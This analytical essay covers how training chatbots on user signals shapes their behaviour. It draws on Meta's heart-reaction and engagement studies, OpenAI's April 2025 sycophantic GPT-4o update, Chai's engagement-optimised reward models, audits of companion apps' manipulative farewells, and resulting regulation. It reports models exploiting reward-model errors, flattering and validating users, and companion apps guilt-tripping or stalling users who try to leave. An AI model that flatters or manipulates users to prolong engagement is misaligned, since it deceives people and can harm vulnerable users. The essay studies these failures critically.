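Han and colleagues' most specific remedy is to count the heart reward only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. With four candidate answers, the training program could discard the unhelpful ones and choose the remaining one with the highest P[Love] score. A goodbye should count as helpful when the user is leaving, but not when they have just asked a question. This would fix the problem left by using separate prompts for each reward, as long as the helpfulness model recognises a premature goodbye.

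Meta already had a framework for training with constraints, which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues introduced in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). Han and colleagues used a variant of it, and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) uses it to filter out maths prompts for which none of the model's attempts is correct. *The Perfect Blend* criticises the common practice of tuning reward weights by human intuition, on the grounds that the results don't generalise. But in the hearts study, Meta limited the goodbyes mainly by trying different weights.

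Han and colleagues also propose cleaner training data, stronger reward models, and better ways to inspect how a model's behaviour has changed. They want to explore other signals too, including trust and retention, but warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's responses.

### Meta's later work on user signals

Meta's researchers have since become more cautious about using reactions as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that the resulting models were unsuitable as direct rewards.

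One reason was the same bias that had affected hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to the chatbot's early clarifying questions, so a model trained on thumbs-up learned to favour long answers over asking questions. And because some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, a reward model could score a response by the conversation's topic and ignore the response's quality.

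The failure of version 12 also influenced their decision. A reward model scored this version's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in the A/B test one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat anything above 65% as a warning that the model may be exploiting the reward model's errors. Annotators' preferences serve as the main reward, and predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only help to rank candidate answers for the training data.

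They also found that a bad habit doesn't always come from the reward model. When they hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps, because language models copy the style of earlier messages. This could help explain why the aggressive version in the hearts study kept saying goodbye once it had started.

The goal in *CharacterFlywheel* was still engagement, and Meta has continued to build models that predict it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a model trained to estimate whether a user would start another session within six hours. Meta uses a score based on this model to decide which training checkpoints and system prompts to A/B test. As with P[Love], Meta calculates the score for new versions on a fixed set of conversations before users see those versions.

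The raw predictions were much less reliable than the 0.95 correlation for hearts might suggest. They were wrong about the direction of the difference in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, and all 31 errors involved models of different capability levels. A formula that combined the prediction with three other inputs, including which model was in the higher capability tier, made no such errors.

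Li and colleagues state that their target "is not user welfare" and that optimising for this target could reward needlessly long interactions. A user may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it didn't work.

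## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the use of user ratings

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year. The company had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are much like Meta's hearts. Meta's model ended up saying goodbye too often, which is annoying but mostly harmless, whereas the new GPT-4o flattered people. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

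### Several changes that looked good separately

For each update, OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. Staff test many small adjustments to this process one at a time, then combine them into a single model and evaluate that model for release.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which it didn't describe but which had been keeping sycophancy in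 check.

Some invented numbers show how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose ChatGPT can give a flattering answer or a candid one, and under the old rewards the flattering answer scores 0.40 less. Three adjustments each move the comparison by 0.15 in favour of flattery. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(d/β), where d is its advantage in reward. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the results are:

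| Adjustments adopted | Flattering answer's advantage | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 1.8% |
| One | −0.25 | 7.6% |
| Two | −0.10 | 27% |
| Three | +0.05 | 62% |

Someone who tested any one adjustment alone would see flattery rise from about 2% of answers to 8%, and might accept that for a benefit elsewhere. When adjustments are combined, their effects on the reward add up, but the model's behaviour changes much faster than the reward. A developer therefore has to retest the combined model for each fault. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

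OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave each reward or an experiment that separates the effects of the adjustments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from user ratings.

### What the checks measured

The update went through four kinds of checks. Results from the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI later said the evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

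The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on the direct harm a malicious user might do with the model, and also covered its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for invented facts and deception, but mostly used them to track progress. Its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the release process.

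Some of the staff who tested the model said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

Finally, the A/B test suggested that the small number of people who tried the new version liked it. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result showed that the training had raised ratings, but it would have looked much the same whether the answers had become more useful or more flattering.

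The update's numbers were good, but a few testers felt that something was wrong with it, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call". That seems right, though the decision was less reckless than it sounds in retrospect. Testers often feel that a new version is slightly off, and a company that stopped every such release would rarely ship anything. The larger mistake was having no test that staff could use to check whether the testers were right.

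### Release and rollback

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and by about Tuesday OpenAI had restored the previous version. Most users therefore had the new version for three or four days.

The rollback may not have removed all of the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that Willison quotes that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI restored the version that came just before the April update. If Altman meant the two most recent updates, the restored version was one of the two he criticised. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but a more balanced model could still flatter people.

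Users liked the update in a test, then helped to expose its flattery within days. This can happen because users rate one answer at a time and have no button for reporting excessive flattery. Somebody who gets a compliment on a business plan may well be pleased with it, and start to doubt it only when every other plan gets the same compliment.

The episode gives some support to Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking. But this change was large and sudden, and people would have had much less to notice if GPT-4o had become slightly more flattering with each of its five major updates.

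### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would change how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, and to look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback in ChatGPT's default behaviour.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on staff's qualitative judgements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would also give some updates first to volunteers who wanted to provide direct feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce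 even subtle changes and to publish the known limitations of incremental updates.

The sycophancy test is the easiest of these to carry out, and it should catch a repeat of the same fault. The promise to take testers' unease seriously matters more for new faults, since nobody will have written tests for them. It's also the hardest to verify, because outsiders don't see the releases that a company holds back.

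OpenAI later said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, but it did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that small corrections would be enough. They thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Training on head-to-head choices

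OpenAI's account starts with the April update. The Wall Street Journal has described a longer history, based mostly on unnamed sources who worked on GPT-4o. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic.

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. According to the Journal's full article, it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model said OpenAI trained a language model to share users' preferences, which you could then "stick… into your algorithm and max out the score". This is a standard reward model, except that the judges are ChatGPT's users instead of paid annotators.

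OpenAI says the reward based on user ratings was new in the April update. The Journal's sources say that head-to-head choices had already shaped GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, which would explain how sycophancy could predate April. Both accounts can be true. If they are, restoring the previous version removed the newer signal but left the effects of the older one in place.

Prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did not score much better on its internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. OpenAI also put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and pick one. It did far better there than expected, and GPT-4o later topped the site's leaderboard.

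The results show that the training improved something that people like but OpenAI's capability tests don't measure. Some of that was probably real quality and some of it flattery. Most people use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting an email, not for science, and an answer can be clearer, better organised and better suited to such tasks without any improvement in reasoning. A count of preferences can't separate this kind of quality from flattery.

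The count also weights every choice equally, however much is at stake. A version that slightly pleases most people can win by a wide margin even if it seriously harms a few, and someone whose delusion it encourages may well vote for it.

The same article reports that the approach greatly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which staff could follow on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". In company meetings and on its internal Slack, OpenAI promoted GPT-4o's contribution to daily use. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the article gives no figure for the increase. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, so outsiders can't tell how much of its popularity came from training on user signals.

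The Journal reported that some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model was so successful with users. OpenAI wrote that it had missed the problem in April. If the Journal's account is accurate, staff had already identified the likely cause, which is hard to reconcile with a simple testing oversight.

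### Reports of harm to vulnerable users

By the spring of 2025, a number of people had become delusional or manic while using GPT-4o for long periods. Some believed they were talking to God, to aliens or to a conscious machine. The Journal reports that a support group has collected 250 cases, the great majority involving ChatGPT. It also reports that OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" to put more resources into understanding and reducing sycophancy.

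Most people had the April update for only a few days, so it can't account for much of what the reports describe. The reports mostly concern people's use of GPT-4o over weeks or months.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is roughly 0.025% to 0.125% of them. The estimate includes emergencies with any cause, and many people in a group that large would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist.

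Some doctors and mental health experts think chatbots can trigger or worsen these conditions because they tend to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI and others say it remains unclear how much AI contributes to causing them, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. Altman went somewhat further that October and acknowledged that a chatbot can aggravate an existing illness, saying that people in "fragile psychiatric situations" who used a model like GPT-4o "can get into a worse one". The evidence that a chatbot can cause an illness in somebody who was well is weaker.

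A collection of cases isn't enough to answer either question, because it doesn't include similar people who used a different model or none. An A/B test does include such a comparison, but the usual test is too small and can miss a serious harm even when someone looks for it. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and a new version raises that by a fifth, to 0.06%. By the same rule of thumb as for thumbs-up rates, detecting this would take about 800,000 people for each version. Across 800 million users, the increase would mean 80,000 more people showing these signs each week.

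OpenAI responded by consulting mental health experts, training its models to answer people in distress more carefully, and sending some conversations to models it considers safer. In October it reported that changes to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, had made answers that did not fully comply with its mental health guidelines 65% less common. This figure measures the chatbot's answers, and the effect on users is unknown.

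### GPT-5 and the attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users were angry and found the new model cold. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

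OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but Joe Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, has objected that such a measure can also track addiction. A person who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for six months will probably come back the next day and say they are very satisfied. In a question session Altman held on Reddit, one user wrote that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count "as a measure of success", and described the model as a friend that the upgrade had killed off.

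That user may have been right about their own case. Some lonely people are probably better off with a warm chatbot than without one. But a satisfaction score would be equally high for somebody who had stopped seeing their friends. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period filters out some bad answers, such as praise for a business plan that then fails, but it doesn't filter out a habit that people enjoy and would regret only if they considered what it had replaced.

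OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If only subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, that figure understates its popularity among them. For example, if 5% of users subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would remain available to developers through OpenAI's API.

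OpenAI also said in the announcement that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It improved the models' personality and added controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. An advantage of controls over a pooled reward is that one person's taste for praise no longer changes everyone else's answers. But the people who turn up the warmth may include those most likely to become dependent on it.

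### The December 2025 memo

By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, and Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. In a memo that the Journal quotes, he made "better use of user signals" the first priority, and gave as an example that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena".

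According to the Journal, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the increased use they bring. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. She also denied that popularity conflicted with research, since OpenAI plans to distribute the benefits of advanced AI through wide adoption.

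User signals can improve a product. In its January announcement, OpenAI listed unnecessary refusals and preachy answers among the things users wanted fixed, and a company that ignored such complaints would make a worse product. But the choice of LM Arena is hard to reconcile with the lessons of April. OpenAI had said seven months earlier that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and LM Arena's feedback is about as short-term as possible, since a visitor compares two answers, picks one and may never think about either again.

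The memo also called for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and facts about the user. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems, because it can lead the chatbot to mirror a person's tone. In its review of the April update, OpenAI had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had found no evidence that it does so broadly.

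### Advertising

In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the code red had postponed OpenAI's advertising plans. The delay was short. AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that ads appeared in the Free and Go plans a few days before GPT-4o was retired.

With ads, OpenAI can earn more when people use ChatGPT more. A subscriber, by contrast, pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the extra 990 use computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. The staff who choose the reward signals and decide which versions to release therefore have a stronger commercial reason than before to prefer a version that people use more. This doesn't mean that OpenAI rewards the model for showing ads or for keeping people talking. Bing's experience with its faulty search results shows that revenue can be a misleading guide to whether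 a product is working.

Some of OpenAI's recent features discourage heavy use. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company responded to lawsuits in October 2026 by pointing to parental controls and reminders to take a break. A company that cared only about time spent would not build a break reminder, although one that users can dismiss with one tap may not shorten many conversations.

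### The lawsuits

The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Ortutay (2025) reported on them the next day in the Associated Press article *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

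State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The October suits came two months after a settlement with Meta over children's safety, which Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts at $18 billion. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they weren't.

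In these cases, the states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and that this encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it.

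Some of the litigation concerns issues other than flattery. The state complaints also cover children's data, poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. In a suit from late October, parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medication before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

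OpenAI replied to the states that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company.

The public evidence supports a charge of carelessness better than one of deliberate manipulation. OpenAI has admitted that it overrode its testers' doubts and had no release test for sycophancy, which its own rules discouraged. The Journal's sources add that staff had warned about user signals and that the company celebrated the growth those signals brought. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting users to become dependent, since a reward based on approval can produce flattery that nobody intended. But the longer a company keeps such a reward after its staff have explained the danger, the less it can call the result an accident.

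## Companion apps that train for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company has published what it optimises for, whereas outsiders have had to piece together from leaks how much OpenAI trained for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper by Chai researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, calls engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot.

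Training for longer conversations can be reasonable, because an AI character is partly entertainment, and a novel that everyone abandons after ten pages has failed. Irvine and colleagues reason that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Microsoft had already judged XiaoIce, an earlier companion chatbot, by the number of turns in a conversation. But a companion can ask its user to stay, which a novel can't, and users can develop strong emotional attachments to companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

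### Labelling replies by whether the user carried on

Paid annotators are slow and expensive, and they can find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are. Chai therefore took its labels from the app's logs. The main label recorded whether the user kept talking:

y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise

The best setting was K = 2. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight are then labelled as engaging and the last two as failures, whether the user left out of boredom or because their bus had arrived.

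The label works especially badly for goodbyes. If a user writes "good night" and the chatbot says it back, the user puts the phone down and the reply gets a 0. If the chatbot instead hints at a secret, the user may ask what it is and then react to the answer, so the hint gets a 1. A reply that irritates the user into explaining twice that they have to go also gets a 1. Training on Meta's heart reactions led a chatbot to end conversations too early, whereas Chai's label rewards replies that prolong them.

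Chai tried two other labels. When a user pressed a button to replace a reply, Chai took this as a sign that the original reply was bad. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

### Picking the best of four replies

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, in a version trained further on novels and other literature. (Ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.) The reward model was much smaller, with 124 million parameters in most of the tests. It read the end of the conversation, up to 256 tokens in the later versions, and estimated

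R(reply) = P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

Each time the user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest R.

Chai trained a reward model on many users' pooled conversations and used it to choose the replies that everyone in the test group saw, leaving the chatbot's own weights unchanged. This limits how far behaviour can shift, because a single choice among four candidates can at most quadruple the frequency of any kind of reply. Meta's later training on hearts didn't have this limit, because it updated the chatbot's weights using the chosen answers, so shifts in behaviour could build up. Irvine and colleagues planned to do this next, training the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations.

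Choosing from 16 candidate replies made conversations 13.6% longer than choosing from four, but took about four times as much computing. Slower replies were also a drawback, since conversations got 3% shorter when Chai added an artificial delay of one second. The company stayed with four candidates.

### Longer conversations and more returning users

Chai randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or to the same chatbot with a reward model, and compared the average number of messages they sent per session. These tests usually ran for 12 hours. A version that beat the previous best then went into a 30-day test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

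A reward model trained on 12 million replies, labelled by whether the user continued, made conversations 51% longer. One trained on retries made them 21% longer. Star ratings did much worse, and a model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect, partly because 84% of rated replies got four stars, leaving it few bad examples to learn from.

More training data lengthened conversations more than a larger reward model did. Ten times as many labelled replies added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5.0. A popular companion app collects more data to learn how to hold people's attention, and a small rival therefore can't easily make up for that with a bigger model.

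The most informative test compared three reward models over 30 days. The figures are changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The gap in retention between the first two versions is 12.6 points, about twice the combined margin of error, so it could still be partly chance. But it fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which impulse can keep a session going while a more reflective self decides whether to open the app again. The developer can also learn from a retry, but not from a further message, that the user read the reply and wanted a different one.

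The paper's abstract obscures this result by reporting that conversations became up to 70% longer, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But the version that raised retention by 30.3% made conversations only 16.8% longer, and a version that lengthened them further retained fewer people. Irvine and colleagues also don't report what share of users normally stayed. If 10 in every 100 new users were normally still active after a month, the best version would have kept 13.

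Chai measured only how much people used the app and how they rated single replies, not whether they felt less lonely, slept worse or saw more or less of their friends. The researchers released a dataset of 50 million partial conversations so that others could build more engaging chatbots, but its labels cover only continuation, retries and star ratings. The experiment is good evidence that a company can increase engagement by training for it, but it doesn't show whether the extra conversation was good for anyone.

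### Later work by Chai and Meta

Chai used the same measure of success in its next well-known paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu et al., 2024). Several small chatbots took turns at random within one conversation, each drawing on the others' earlier replies. In a 30-day A/B test, a blend of three models matched or beat a much larger OpenAI model on engagement and retention. Variety may be part of the appeal, which would be a benign way to hold someone's interest.

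Meta competes with Chai through the AI characters on Instagram and its other apps. In its CharacterFlywheel work, Meta kept engagement as the goal but chose not to directly reward its models for replies that were predicted to keep users talking. Other companion app companies rarely explain their rewards in as much detail as Chai or Meta, so researchers have mostly had to study how the apps behave.

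### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because a reply that prolongs the conversation goes against what the user has just said they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play a human user, chat with each companion and then say goodbye, and collected 200 farewells per app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back.

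Across the first five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, even though it had published a training method that rewards this kind of reply. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, gave no manipulative replies.

A published reward isn't enough to predict how a product behaves two years later. Chai may have changed its training or added safeguards since 2023. The audit doesn't show whether it did, or where the other apps' replies came from. A developer could write such lines into a script or tell the model in its system prompt to be clingy. On apps with many characters, describing a character as a jealous boyfriend may be enough. A model trained on fiction could also have learned the behaviour from the many scenes in which one person begs another not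 to go. Training on user data could strengthen any of these habits or create new ones. To separate the causes, a company would have to compare its model's replies to the same goodbyes before and after that training.

Flourish, a well-being app, shows that a companion can let people leave a conversation, although users may expect different things from a well-being app than from a romantic character.

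De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This multiple is large partly because people have little reason to answer a plain goodbye. For example, if the neutral group had sent one further message for every four people, 14 times as many would be an average of 3.5 per person.

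People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. This casts doubt on Chai's assumption that people keep talking to a chatbot because they like its replies, since angry messages also make a conversation longer.

Participants who saw the tactics also felt more manipulated, and were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to other people. They reacted most strongly to needy or coercive replies. A company that trained its companion to retain users over several months might therefore remove replies in which the companion describes grabbing the user's arm. It would have much less reason to remove teasing hints of a secret, which work through curiosity and cause less resentment. However, participants were stating their intentions after a short chat with an unfamiliar companion, and someone who has talked to the same character every night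 for a year may react quite differently.

### Loneliness and other outcomes

Companions do seem to help some people. In an earlier set of studies, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and other colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people also felt less lonely after their sessions. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

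The experiments are better evidence than the survey, since people disappointed by Replika were less likely to still be using it when the survey took place. But people could feel less lonely after each chat and still become lonelier over a year if the chats replace time with friends. The benefit also appeared after short sessions, and nothing in these studies suggests that people would have felt even less lonely if the chatbot had talked them out of leaving.

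The most serious reports of harm concern teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, alleging that his months of conversations with one of its characters had contributed to his suicide. The company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. As with the lawsuits against OpenAI, one case can't establish how often companions cause harm, but it explains why most of the new rules focus on children.

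### California's SB 243

California came close to regulating engagement directly. An early draft of its Senate Bill 243, which Legiplex reproduces, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Slot machines pay out this way, which is notoriously effective at keeping people playing. The same sentence of the draft covered chatbots that encouraged "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

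The draft regulated the product's behaviour and didn't mention training. An operator that chose every reply to prolong the conversation would still have struggled to argue that it was taking reasonable steps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, supporters included the California State Association of Psychiatrists, and industry groups opposed the bill.

Legislators later took the sentence out. Built In, a technology news site, reports that the limits on rewards and the mandatory outside audits were dropped during negotiations, and that a national association of paediatricians and some other safety advocates then withdrew their support. The first major provision listed in a later California Legislature analysis of the bill is a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but only where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.

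The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI, maintain protocols against suicide and self-harm content, and report each year on the crisis notifications they issue. Minors get further protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and people can sue over violations.

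The law therefore mostly requires disclosure, with some rules on behaviour in a crisis or towards children. It does not regulate the training objective, and a companion that has told an adult it is a machine could still beg them not to leave.

The original sentence might have made the law worse. "Encouraging increased engagement" is vague enough to cover a chatbot that invites a depressed user to talk again tomorrow, which could be the right thing to do. A narrower rule against obstructing someone who has said goodbye would have been easier to apply and to test, since De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how to audit for such obstruction.

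### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about AI companions. It named Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not Chai or the maker of Replika. The commission wants to know how the companies make money from engagement, generate replies, and develop and approve characters. An FTC resolution adds questions about how they test for negative effects before and after release.

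These questions address the training objective more directly than anything in SB 243. If a company uses predicted conversation length as a reward, a full answer about how it generates replies ought to include that. But the inquiry itself doesn't regulate companies, because the FTC is conducting it under a power to do studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

The FTC had still not published its findings as of 23 June 2026, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said the agency had chosen the firms very selectively because it didn't want the study to last forever, and that he didn't want to publish a report on an industry that had since changed. MLex also counted at least seven states with specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors.

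### Europe's proposals on dependency and addictive design

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç wrote that the EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions, though its general laws on AI, online platforms and data protection might apply to them. Members of the European Parliament had asked for more in a non-binding resolution, *Protection of minors online* (2025), which they adopted by 483 votes to 82. The Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes a proposed minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without a parent's permission.

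The European Commission has since proposed two laws that would. It published the first, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

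These rules regulate behaviour and design. As Roeingh points out, Article 14 doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training can produce the empathic, agreeable manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The memory rule wouldn't have prevented much of what Chai did in 2023, since a reward model that reads 256 tokens can pick the most engaging reply without any record of earlier conversations. The ban on creating dependency might have applied, but dependency develops over weeks or months, so a provider that tests its chatbot for 12 hours, as Chai often did, won't detect it.

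The second proposal is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital products. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The new act would let adults switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or that it could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

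The foreseeability wording matters for pooled learning because training can produce a manipulative goodbye that nobody designed. A company that rewards its model for keeping conversations going would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen this, especially now that researchers have published an audit. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, says the right to switch features off would extend to AI features that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. The draft also covered autoplay, rewards for daily streaks and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

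Another clause could apply more directly to how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". EU consumer law forbids unfair practices that distort such decisions, so a companion app that guilt-trips a user into staying might break the law even if the user never pays.

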